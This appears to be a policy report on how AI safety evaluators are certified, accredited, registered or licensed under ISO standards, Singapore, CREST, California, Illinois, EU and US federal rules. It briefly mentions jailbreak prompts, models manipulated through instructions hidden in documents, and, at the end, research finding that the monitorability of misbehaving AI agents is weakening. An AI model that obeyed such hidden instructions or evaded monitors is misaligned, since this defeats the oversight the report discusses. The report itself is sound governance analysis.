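Another question is whether an accreditation body has been involved at all. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has formed a partnership with QuantPi, which runs its AI testing platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories. A firm can align itself with a standard without the outside assessment that accreditation requires. TÜV SÜD has reviewed QuantPi's work and considers it scientifically robust, which is useful evidence, though it comes from a partner.

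Even if every step of accreditation is reliable, the client learns only about what the standard covers, which may not include tests for dangerous abilities.

### What the ISO/IEC standards require

ISO/IEC 17024 requires bodies that certify people to analyse the job, define the competence it calls for, examine candidates fairly and consistently, and set rules for renewing certificates. It does not prescribe a practical examination, so a multiple-choice test can comply if the certifier shows that it measures that competence. Accreditation under the standard is good evidence that an examination is fair and well constructed, but the client still has to find out what the examination covers. ISO is revising the standard, and ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* discusses the risks and opportunities that AI creates for certifiers.

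ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, comes closest to covering evaluation skill. A laboratory must define the education, training, skills and experience that each role needs, supervise its staff and authorise specific people to carry out each test. Assessors normally watch staff at work. The laboratory must also validate its methods and estimate the uncertainty of its results, so one that reported a score of 50% from 20 tasks with no margin of error would have trouble gaining accreditation.

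The standard also expects laboratories to compare their results with those of others where suitable comparisons exist. Few exist for safety evaluations, apart from the government institutes' joint exercises. An accreditation body assessing an AI testing laboratory today would therefore have to rely more on documents and observation than it does in chemistry.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets AI-specific requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, in addition to those in the general standard for such bodies. Their audit teams must understand AI technology, its risks and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor with this knowledge can judge how a developer manages its work, including whether it reviews its safety evaluations, but may be unable to tell that the developer gave the model too few attempts in them.

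Some fields have a standard for individual testers. ISO/IEC (2026) sets minimum knowledge and skills for people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. This is possible because cryptographic testers already share detailed requirements and test methods, which AI evaluators are only starting to write. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which Enterprise Singapore expects to make results easier to reproduce and compare. It would not set competence requirements for testers.

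### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on May 18, 2026 and launched it on October 14, two weeks after the planned quarter ended. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. AI TAP is accreditation in that it attests to an organisation's competence to test, but it does not come from the national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council. The council runs a separate programme for certifiers of AI management systems, described in its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

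AI TAP addresses a real problem, which is that clients without expertise cannot easily tell tailored testing from generic testing. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says that many testers simply run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules) against a client's system. He told The Straits Times that proper testing has to fit the application, its tools and the threats it faces (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026).

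The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria. Only one concerns testing. To assess it, the foundation checks the services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which covers five main risks, suitable tests for them and how to interpret the results. The other four are good standing, sound finances, operational readiness and abilities that match the firm's declared business. To be in good standing, a firm needs a relevant track record and must commit to doing business in Singapore, a condition that has more to do with economic policy than with skill.

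The foundation stresses documentation and expects "reasonable proof of findings". Assessors can learn a lot from a firm's past reports, especially if they ask how it reached each conclusion. But the published criteria include no practical test, such as having the firm examine a system whose flaws the assessors already know. A firm could write convincing reports and still miss most of the flaws in the systems it tests, and the criteria would not reveal its error rate.

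The first five firms to gain accreditation were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. All five were among the seven that had publicly expressed interest in May. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may have failed, still be waiting or never have applied. Without the number of applicants, outsiders can't tell whether the "meaningful and practical bar" described in GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) has excluded anyone.

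The foundation says that accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm has tested are safe, and that it doesn't cover changes made after a test. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that it recognises only the specific abilities a firm has demonstrated, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. Applicants pay no fees, so small firms can afford to apply.

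IMDA published a second starter kit, for testing AI agents, on the day it announced the five firms, so the assessors can hardly have judged them against the finished version. Both kits are for organisations that build or use applications. A firm that can stop a bank's chatbot from revealing account details has a valuable skill, but it may not know how to measure whether the underlying model could help someone produce a virus.

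### CREST's accreditation for security testing of AI

CREST is an international not-for-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms and is also a trade association for the industry. In 2026 it introduced two AI accreditations. The first, announced on July 28 (Simpson, 2026), covers how firms use AI in their own work, including penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). The second, Security Testing of AI, followed on August 25 and covers firms' ability to test AI systems.

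The first ten firms on CREST's AI list, named in Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, earned the July accreditation. This shows that a firm uses AI responsibly when it attacks an ordinary network, but not that it can test an AI system, though a hurried buyer might easily think it does.

For the August accreditation, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions, according to Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026). The firm must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms that are not CREST members can also apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

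CREST also assesses "practitioner competence". It generally assesses companies and examines individuals separately, as Counter Terror Business' *CREST* describes, and several of its penetration-testing examinations include practical work. These examinations give CREST a stronger basis than AI TAP has for judging individual testers' skills. But in its announcements of the AI scheme, CREST mentions no examination in testing AI systems, and a tester who has shown they can break into a network may never have manipulated a model through instructions hidden in a document.

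The scheme covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, tools, memory and connections to other software. Several of the failures of 2026 occurred in these parts, and a competent penetration tester would probably have found the open internet route in Irregular's test environment. CREST's accreditation may therefore be more relevant to securing safety evaluations than to carrying them out. Its testers check whether an attacker could subvert an AI system, but a perfectly secure model may still be very good at designing malware, which is the kind of ability evaluators look for when they test what a model could do for an attacker.

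### Certificates for individuals

Individuals can earn many certificates in AI audit, governance and security. The best known differ considerably in who is eligible and how long they remain valid.

| Certificate | Syllabus | Examination | Experience required | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Auditing AI management systems | Written | Five years of work, two of them in AI management, and 300 hours of auditing | Every three years |
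| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | AI governance, operations and audit techniques | Multiple-choice | An established audit qualification | Yearly training |
| IAPP AI Governance Professional | Law, risk and governance | Multiple-choice | None | Every two years |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Securing AI systems, AI-enabled threats, AI security tools, governance | Multiple-choice and simulated tasks | None, though CompTIA recommends some | Every three years |
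| ISTQB AI Testing, version 2.0 | Testing input data, models and their development | Multiple-choice | ISTQB's Foundation certificate | None |

Two of these certificates were recently accredited. PECB (2026) became the first body to earn UKAS accreditation for certifying people in ISO/IEC 42001, effective August 18. On the same day, CompTIA (2026) announced that ANAB had accredited SecAI+. Both accreditations are under ISO/IEC 17024, so an outside body has checked how PECB and CompTIA run their certification. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) names another certificate accredited under this standard, the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, but it is mainly for people who build AI systems.

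An employer can probably learn more from PECB's experience requirement than from its examination. Someone with 300 hours of auditing has at least dealt with uncooperative clients and incomplete records. But the hours don't prove the work was good, and because they concern management systems, a certificate holder could be excellent at auditing a developer's procedures without ever having tested a model.

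The CT-AI certificate from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, comes closer to the technical work. Its syllabus covers the probabilistic behaviour of AI systems, which is important when deciding how many attempts to give a model. According to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*, the new syllabus no longer covers using AI to test ordinary software, as the earlier version did. Candidates can still take the old English examination until April 21, 2027, so two people with the same certificate may have studied different material. BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommends the qualification both to testers and to managers who want a basic understanding, so it is unlikely to test for expertise.

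Computer security has a more demanding kind of examination. The training company OffSec runs one in which candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and must then write a report. It has extended this hands-on approach to AI red teaming. Such an examination is much better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice paper, because candidates cannot pass merely by recognising the right answer. However, it still tests one person working alone against systems designed to be breakable.

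None of the five syllabuses in the table is designed to teach people to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. CompTIA's covers AI-enabled threats, but from the viewpoint of someone defending an organisation. The certificates largely leave out elicitation, human uplift trials and the interpretation of results, which is understandable because evaluators learn much of this on unreleased models that exam candidates cannot use.

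### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government wants to fill some of these gaps by creating a profession of AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market at 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. Safety evaluation is a tiny part of this market, and most of the future profession would do work such as checking hiring software for bias.

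The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals. It argued against certifying processes mainly because best practice is still emerging, so a certificate might give a false impression of consensus and discourage firms from improving their methods. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it cost too much. The government found too few standards to accredit firms against.

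The first argument is good, but it also applies to certifying people, because an examiner has to decide which methods are right. Certifying people may still do less harm, because a competent person can change methods when the evidence changes, while a certified process stays fixed until someone certifies a new one.

The roadmap distinguishes professional certification from professional registration. Certification gives people a chance to develop expertise in a subject, while in registration a regulated authority assesses their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Registration in this sense is more demanding than entry on an official list, which may require no proof of skill.

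Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The government also found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing AI assurance certificates. PECB's accreditation has since changed that for management-system auditors, but not for people who test models.

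The government has made progress, but slowly. It promised a consortium in September 2025 and launched it in June 2026, with BCS as chair. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the consortium's first-year mandate includes a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from the companies they assess. techUK's *One year on* reports that all three are under way. BCS has added a registration process to the plan for the code of ethics, but a promise to behave ethically does not prove that someone can do the job.

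The framework is the part most likely to affect evaluation skill, because examiners need an agreed description of competence before they can test for it. Certification may start with auditing, as the roadmap suggests. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, including methods for highly capable AI systems. Better methods could eventually give examiners more to test. For now, British evaluators of the most advanced models have no professional qualification available to them.

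### What each credential attests

| Credential | What it attests | Is skill tested by doing? | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECB Lead Auditor | Knowledge and experience of auditing AI management systems | No, though auditing experience counts | Ability to test a model |
| ISACA and IAPP certificates | Knowledge of AI auditing or governance | No | Ability to run or check technical tests |
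| CompTIA SecAI+ | Knowledge of securing AI systems and using AI in security | Partly, in simulated tasks | Ability to draw out a model's dangerous abilities |
| ISTQB AI Testing | Knowledge of how to test AI-based software | No | Practical skill, and whether old knowledge is still current |
| OffSec AI red teaming | Ability to attack AI systems | Yes | Skill in biology, statistics and interpretation |
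| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A laboratory's competence in listed tests | Yes, assessors normally watch | Competence in other tests, and what the results mean for real danger |
| Accreditation using ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier's competence to audit AI management systems | Yes, assessors normally observe audits | Competence to test models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A developer's system for managing AI | No | Whether its safety evaluations are correct |
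| Singapore's AI TAP | A firm's competence in specific tests of AI applications, and its business soundness | No practical test in the published criteria | How many flaws it misses, and any skill with the most advanced models |
| CREST Security Testing of AI | A firm's methods, staff and controls for testing the security of AI systems | Partly, through examinations in ordinary penetration testing | Its staff's practical skill with AI, and its ability to measure what a model could do for an attacker |

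## Laws on who may evaluate AI systems

No American or European law yet requires people who test advanced models for dangerous abilities to hold any of these credentials. Lawmakers have instead begun to set their own conditions, which range from filling in a form to convincing a public body of one's expertise.

### Registration, designation, licensing and a duty to hire

From January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 will require people to register on an official list before they audit an AI system's compliance with state law.

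Designation gives an official title to organisations that can show they qualify. Under California's SB 813, an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO). An auditor that does not apply, or that the state rejects, may still work without the title.

Under licensing, an authority checks each applicant's competence, and anyone it rejects may not practise. California licenses accountants through its Board of Accountancy. The state does not license AI evaluators, although a report to the governor proposed this in November 2026.

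A government can also place duties on evaluators' clients instead of regulating the evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a competent outside auditor every year from 2028, but the state does not vet the auditors first.

AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state, but the state will not test their skill when they do. An incompetent firm can get a registration number by filling in the form honestly and paying the fee. The law is easy to mistake for a licensing law because auditing without registration will be illegal and the state can remove auditors from the register.

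California regulates who may conduct audits but does not require any developer to be audited. Illinois requires audits of large developers but barely regulates who conducts them.

### Registering as an auditor in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. The registration law covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so checking whether a company followed its framework would probably count as such an audit. Measuring whether a model can help someone make a virus probably would not, unless it was done as part of that check. Many of the external evaluators who test models before release may therefore never have to register.

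An auditor that registers must give the state:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws it audits against
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which cites the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

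The state will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor with no certifications can simply say so.

The explanation of accuracy claims is the most informative item. A firm that advertises that it catches 90% of flawed models will have to explain how it knows this, and readers will see whether it has ever tried a test with planted flaws. But a firm that makes no accuracy claims need not explain anything, and any firm may redact trade secrets.

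The law does require competence once an audit begins. The people assigned to it must together have the necessary knowledge, skills and abilities, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. This suits safety evaluation, where the necessary skills are usually spread across a team. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and state in their reports what they did not assess and what evidence or access they lacked.

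The weak point of AB 1405 is enforcement. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, may investigate when somebody reports a violation. It can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. However, the auditor delivers its report to the client, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. The auditor's employees and the client are therefore best placed to notice poor work. The law protects the employees from retaliation, but the client may be content with a lenient audit.

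The law treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to meet its requirements on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, which also require competence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the Board of Accountancy for investigation, and the board would then have to decide whether the accountant knew enough about AI.

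The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, that registered auditors would have to meet. It could use this power to make registration considerably more demanding without a new law.

### Becoming an independent verification organization

Unlike AB 1405, which requires only disclosure, SB 813 requires applicants to prove they are qualified. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence; the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use; evidence that it meets the agency's criteria; and any documents the agency needs to verify the application.

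The agency has not yet written those criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
- employs or otherwise engages people with "sufficient technical expertise"
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on what it finds.

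The law does not define "sufficient", so its meaning depends almost entirely on the criteria. The law would allow the agency to accept CVs and sample reports, much as Singapore's accreditation programme relies heavily on documents. It would also allow the agency to have applicants examine models with planted flaws, and to refuse the title to those who missed too many or raised too many false alarms.

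Under an earlier version of the bill from June, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would have written safety standards, and IVOs would have certified that a system went well beyond the legal minimum. An IVO would have had to be able to assess a system's safety and reliability, identify foreseeable risks, verify that the remaining risk was appropriate, and decide whether the system needed continued monitoring. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state standards, which the software industry group BSA welcomed. The final law has a shorter description of what an IVO must be able to do, but adds the conditions on staff and independence.

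The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. The June version did not list cybersecurity lapses, so legislators may have added them because of the summer's break-ins. A firm that left a test environment connected to the internet, as Irregular did, could lose its designation on this ground alone.

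The law is slightly unclear about who can apply. It defines an IVO as a kind of auditor, and an auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits. But under another clause, an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. This suggests that a group such as SecureBio, which tests models and does not audit companies' paperwork, could become an IVO.

The IVO title has modest benefits so far, because no developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that an audit met a standard identified under the law, though the audit does not settle the case. This benefit seems to depend on the standard the auditor followed, so a developer might also get it from a competent auditor without the title.

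### The deadlines

SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029 to open the registry. Newsom moved up both deadlines on September 18. Under State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish the requirements for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and open the registry by December 1, 2027.

A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the date for the registry as May 1 in one place and December 1 in another, but the order sets May 1 as the deadline only for the IVO criteria.

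The order did not change the January 1, 2029 date when registration becomes compulsory. If the agency meets its new deadline, auditors will be able to register voluntarily for 13 months before then. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an auditor could not use it to sue the agency for missing the deadline.

The earlier first deadline gives the agency less than eight months from the signing of SB 813 to write its criteria, instead of almost sixteen. It can review documents on that timetable, but building a set of flawed and clean models for applicants to examine would be much harder. The law requires the agency to revise its criteria regularly, so it could add a practical test later.

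### The proposal to license evaluators

Newsom's order also gave the agency until November 16 to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law. He released the resulting report on November 18. The advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to the announcement published in Random Lengths News.

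The report recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licences of any that fail to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reported. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. An IVO that lost its licence would presumably lose the right to do this compulsory work, which might be most of its business, whereas an IVO that loses its designation under SB 813 loses only a title.

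Licensed IVOs would do more than designated ones. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would set baseline standards, and the IVOs would turn them into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state would therefore have to judge whether a firm can design good tests as well as run them. To revoke a licence for lack of expertise, it would also need a way to tell when a firm's evaluation skills had become outdated, which the firm's original application would do little to show.

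The report also suggests that state officials, and not developers, might choose which evaluator examines which company. That would mainly affect evaluators' independence.

The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills to enact them from December 7, when they return to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but he did not mention licences for evaluators in the statement CalMatters quoted.

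Newsom's position on outside scrutiny has changed considerably. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). An early version of SB 53 also included an annual audit, but the legislature removed it before he signed the bill in 2025.

### The audit duty in Illinois

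Illinois's SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does. Starting in 2028, it also requires an outside auditor to check every year whether they have done so, which California does not require.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to technical experts. The second condition is fairly lenient, because a firm that knows auditing but little about AI could meet it by hiring specialists. This may be the only practical arrangement for now, since few organisations are skilled in both auditing and AI.

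According to the Assembly committee's summary, auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but AI auditing has nothing comparable. In a letter on AB 1405 that the committee quotes, California business groups complained that the field lacked standard audit procedures and a framework for auditors' professional conduct.

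An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can have the full report, while the public gets a summary.

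These disclosures help officials judge an auditor's competence, but only after the audit. If a report on biological risk lists no biologist, the attorney general can ask why. No official has to approve the auditor beforehand, so the developer, which pays the auditor, is the first to judge whether the auditor's competence is "demonstrated".

Compliance audits are also limited in scope. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the hacking test it committed to in its framework without noticing that the model had too few attempts. A good auditor would raise the problem anyway, but a mediocre one could miss it and still complete the audit the law requires.

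### The European code of practice

The European Union has the most detailed description of a qualified evaluator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the law in other ways.

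Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being tested, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

For evaluation teams in general, the code's examples of relevant qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent research or engineering experience, having developed a published or widely used evaluation method for the risk in question, and three years' work in a directly relevant field.

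These examples are indirect signs of skill, since none of them shows how often a person misses a flaw. The requirement for experience in evaluating models matters because a virologist with a doctorate may not know how to stop a model from refusing half the questions. An outsider can check the examples against a CV, but can hardly check "sufficient technical expertise" that way.

A developer may do without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as another model whose risk is already known to be acceptable. It may also do without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

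The second exception could matter a great deal, because so few organisations are suitable. The more strictly a developer interprets "qualified", the more easily it can conclude that nobody qualified is available. A high standard with this exception could therefore lead to fewer outside tests, unless regulators check how hard the developer looked for an evaluator.

The developer is the first to judge whether an evaluator is qualified. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the duties behind the code. A developer that chose an obviously unsuitable evaluator would therefore run some risk, but the Commission does not publish a list of approved evaluators.

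### Federal proposals in the United States

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, according to *AI: The Washington Report* (July 2026), a newsletter on AI policy. The agencies do the testing themselves, so the order does not need to specify which private evaluators are competent.

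The September pledge by six AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator is also voluntary, and no federal agency is responsible for approving a company's choice.

A draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would change this. A federal center would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify that they complied with the act and to assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. That assessment goes further than the Illinois audit, because an IVO could find a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it faithfully.

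The draft lets CAISI define competence. CAISI would set the qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice, and could suspend or revoke licences. It would need far more than its present budget to examine applicants properly while also testing models itself.

The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, Congress could replace the Illinois audit and some of California's rules with a federal system before the states had learned much from their own laws.

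In June, Anthropic published a proposed framework that would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The framework specifies in some detail what the evaluator should see and publish, but it suggests only that the government develop standards and explore licensing for evaluators' qualifications.

Any such bill is unlikely to pass easily. If the current Congress does not pass the pending Frontier Act by early January, it will lapse, like any other unpassed bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will then hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 40 Republicans in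 the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, might win that many votes.

### Who decides whether an evaluator is competent

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Competence required | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | A team with the knowledge, skills and abilities the audit needs | The auditor itself, then the state if someone complains |
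| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by May 1, 2027 | Ability to assess risks, and staff with sufficient technical expertise | The Government Operations Agency, before it grants the title |
| California recommendations | Proposal | Technical expertise | The state, when it grants a licence and afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Demonstrated competence and access to technical experts | The developer, when it hires |
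| EU code of practice | Voluntary code that supports binding duties | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | For the federal center to define | The federal center, when it grants a licence and afterwards |

The EU code is the most precise of these, and the California and federal licensing proposals would give a public body the most power, but no instrument combines a precise definition with an official check in advance. Lawmakers have some reason to be vague. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and a legislature that fixed a list of approved methods in 2026 might well have to rewrite it in 2027.

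A hypothetical firm illustrates how the rules differ in practice. Its staff have doctorates in machine learning, but they run public benchmarks with default prompts and record a model's every refusal as an inability to do the task. The firm could register under AB 1405 by describing its procedure truthfully. A developer in Illinois could hire it and cite the doctorates as proof of competence. Under the EU code, the firm would struggle to show expertise in biology or computer security, but a developer that wanted an easy test might overlook this until the AI Office asked questions.

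SB 813 gives the state the best chance of stopping the firm before it starts work, because applicants must submit the methods they propose to use. But the official who reads the application has to know that default prompts are a weakness. The law requires the Government Operations Agency, which is not a testing institute, to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and allows it to consult auditors and IVOs. The agency will therefore get much of its idea of a competent evaluator from the companies that IVOs assess and from the organisations that want to become IVOs.

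## Arguments for and against certifying evaluators now

An official who can't tell good methods from bad could rely on a certificate or accreditation instead, if a trustworthy one existed. The case for requiring such a credential has four premises:

1. Clients and regulators cannot judge evaluators' skill themselves.
2. Examiners can judge it.
3. Evaluators who earn the credential do better work than those who don't.
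4. Requiring the credential would therefore raise the general level.

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants AI to have the same institutions as financial auditing and product safety before the next failure. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes how those fields acquired standards, licences and accreditation over decades, usually after a crisis, so that strangers now trust an auditor's opinion or a safety mark on a toaster. Desai, the head of Schellman, points out that the pledge AI companies signed at the White House in September does not define who is qualified to assess them, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

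Both have an interest in the outcome, since Fathom wants its law to succeed and Schellman sells accredited assurance. Shea Brown, whom Fathom quotes on the need for accreditation, runs BABL AI, which trains and certifies auditors. Something similar has wider support. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). However, supporters of such standards may want rules for how evaluations are done without wanting evaluators to sit an examination.

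The best evidence of what practitioners think is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. It draws on interviews with 15 people between November 2024 and February 2025, including auditors, model evaluators, experts on technical standards and providers of training or certificates. Nearly all thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed on who should award it, and many suggested their own organisation.

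The study mainly covers AI assurance in general, such as checking hiring software for bias. Only two of the 13 participants whose field it lists worked in model evaluation. The study is also not fully independent of Fathom's article, since Brown took part in both.

### Can clients and regulators judge evaluators themselves?

Brown told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Candidates look impressive on LinkedIn, but a client has no way of knowing whether they have ever done the work. That is surely true of a hospital or a bank, but much less true of the companies that buy most tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own expert evaluators, and can probably judge SecureBio or Irregular better than a certifier could. The field is also so small that buyers can often judge evaluators by reputation.

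A developer that can recognise a rigorous evaluator may still prefer a lenient one, and officials and the public have to decide whether to believe the result. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires them to describe how they use outside assessors but does not say who is qualified. According to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a developer complies equally well whether it uses rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants".

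Reputation will also be less useful as the field grows, because the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will probably attract unknown firms. Customers' reviews can replace credentials in some trades where customers can judge the work, as when a homeowner sees whether the roof still leaks. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that customers on a website for hiring home-improvement workers responded more to reviews than to licences. A developer's praise of its evaluator means little, however, because the developer may never find out that the evaluator missed a dangerous ability.

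Clients must also judge the credential itself. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, "but it's hard to know which". This weakens the argument for certification but doesn't defeat it, because investigating one certifier is much less work than investigating fifty evaluators, and a government could do it once for everybody. The argument's premise holds well enough for officials, so a credential should be designed for them.

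### Is the work settled enough to examine?

Sceptics can cite *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, but it meant certifying AI systems as safe, not certifying evaluators. Evaluators could be tested even while the science is immature, just as medical schools can examine students on a disease that nobody can cure. An examiner could, for example, fail any candidate who declared a model safe on evidence that cannot show it.

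The post still matters, because examiners need correct answers and AISI listed important questions that had no answers. Evaluators did not know how much of a model's full ability their tests could draw out, when a quick automated test could replace weeks of work by experts, or whether tests of agents should use narrow tasks or realistic, open-ended ones.

Other parts of the job were already settled enough to examine, and few experts would defend a candidate who got them wrong. AISI keeps the tasks for tuning its prompts separate from those for the final test, which is standard practice in machine learning. It calibrates AI graders against human experts and warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. If the imagined attacker is a novice, the test prompts should be ones a novice would write.

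AISI's later publications don't suggest that the science has matured enough to certify models. By May 2026, the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its sets of hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that faster trend.

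In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published research on monitoring, which means catching AI agents that misbehave in use. Developers commonly have a second AI read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the properties that make this possible, and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

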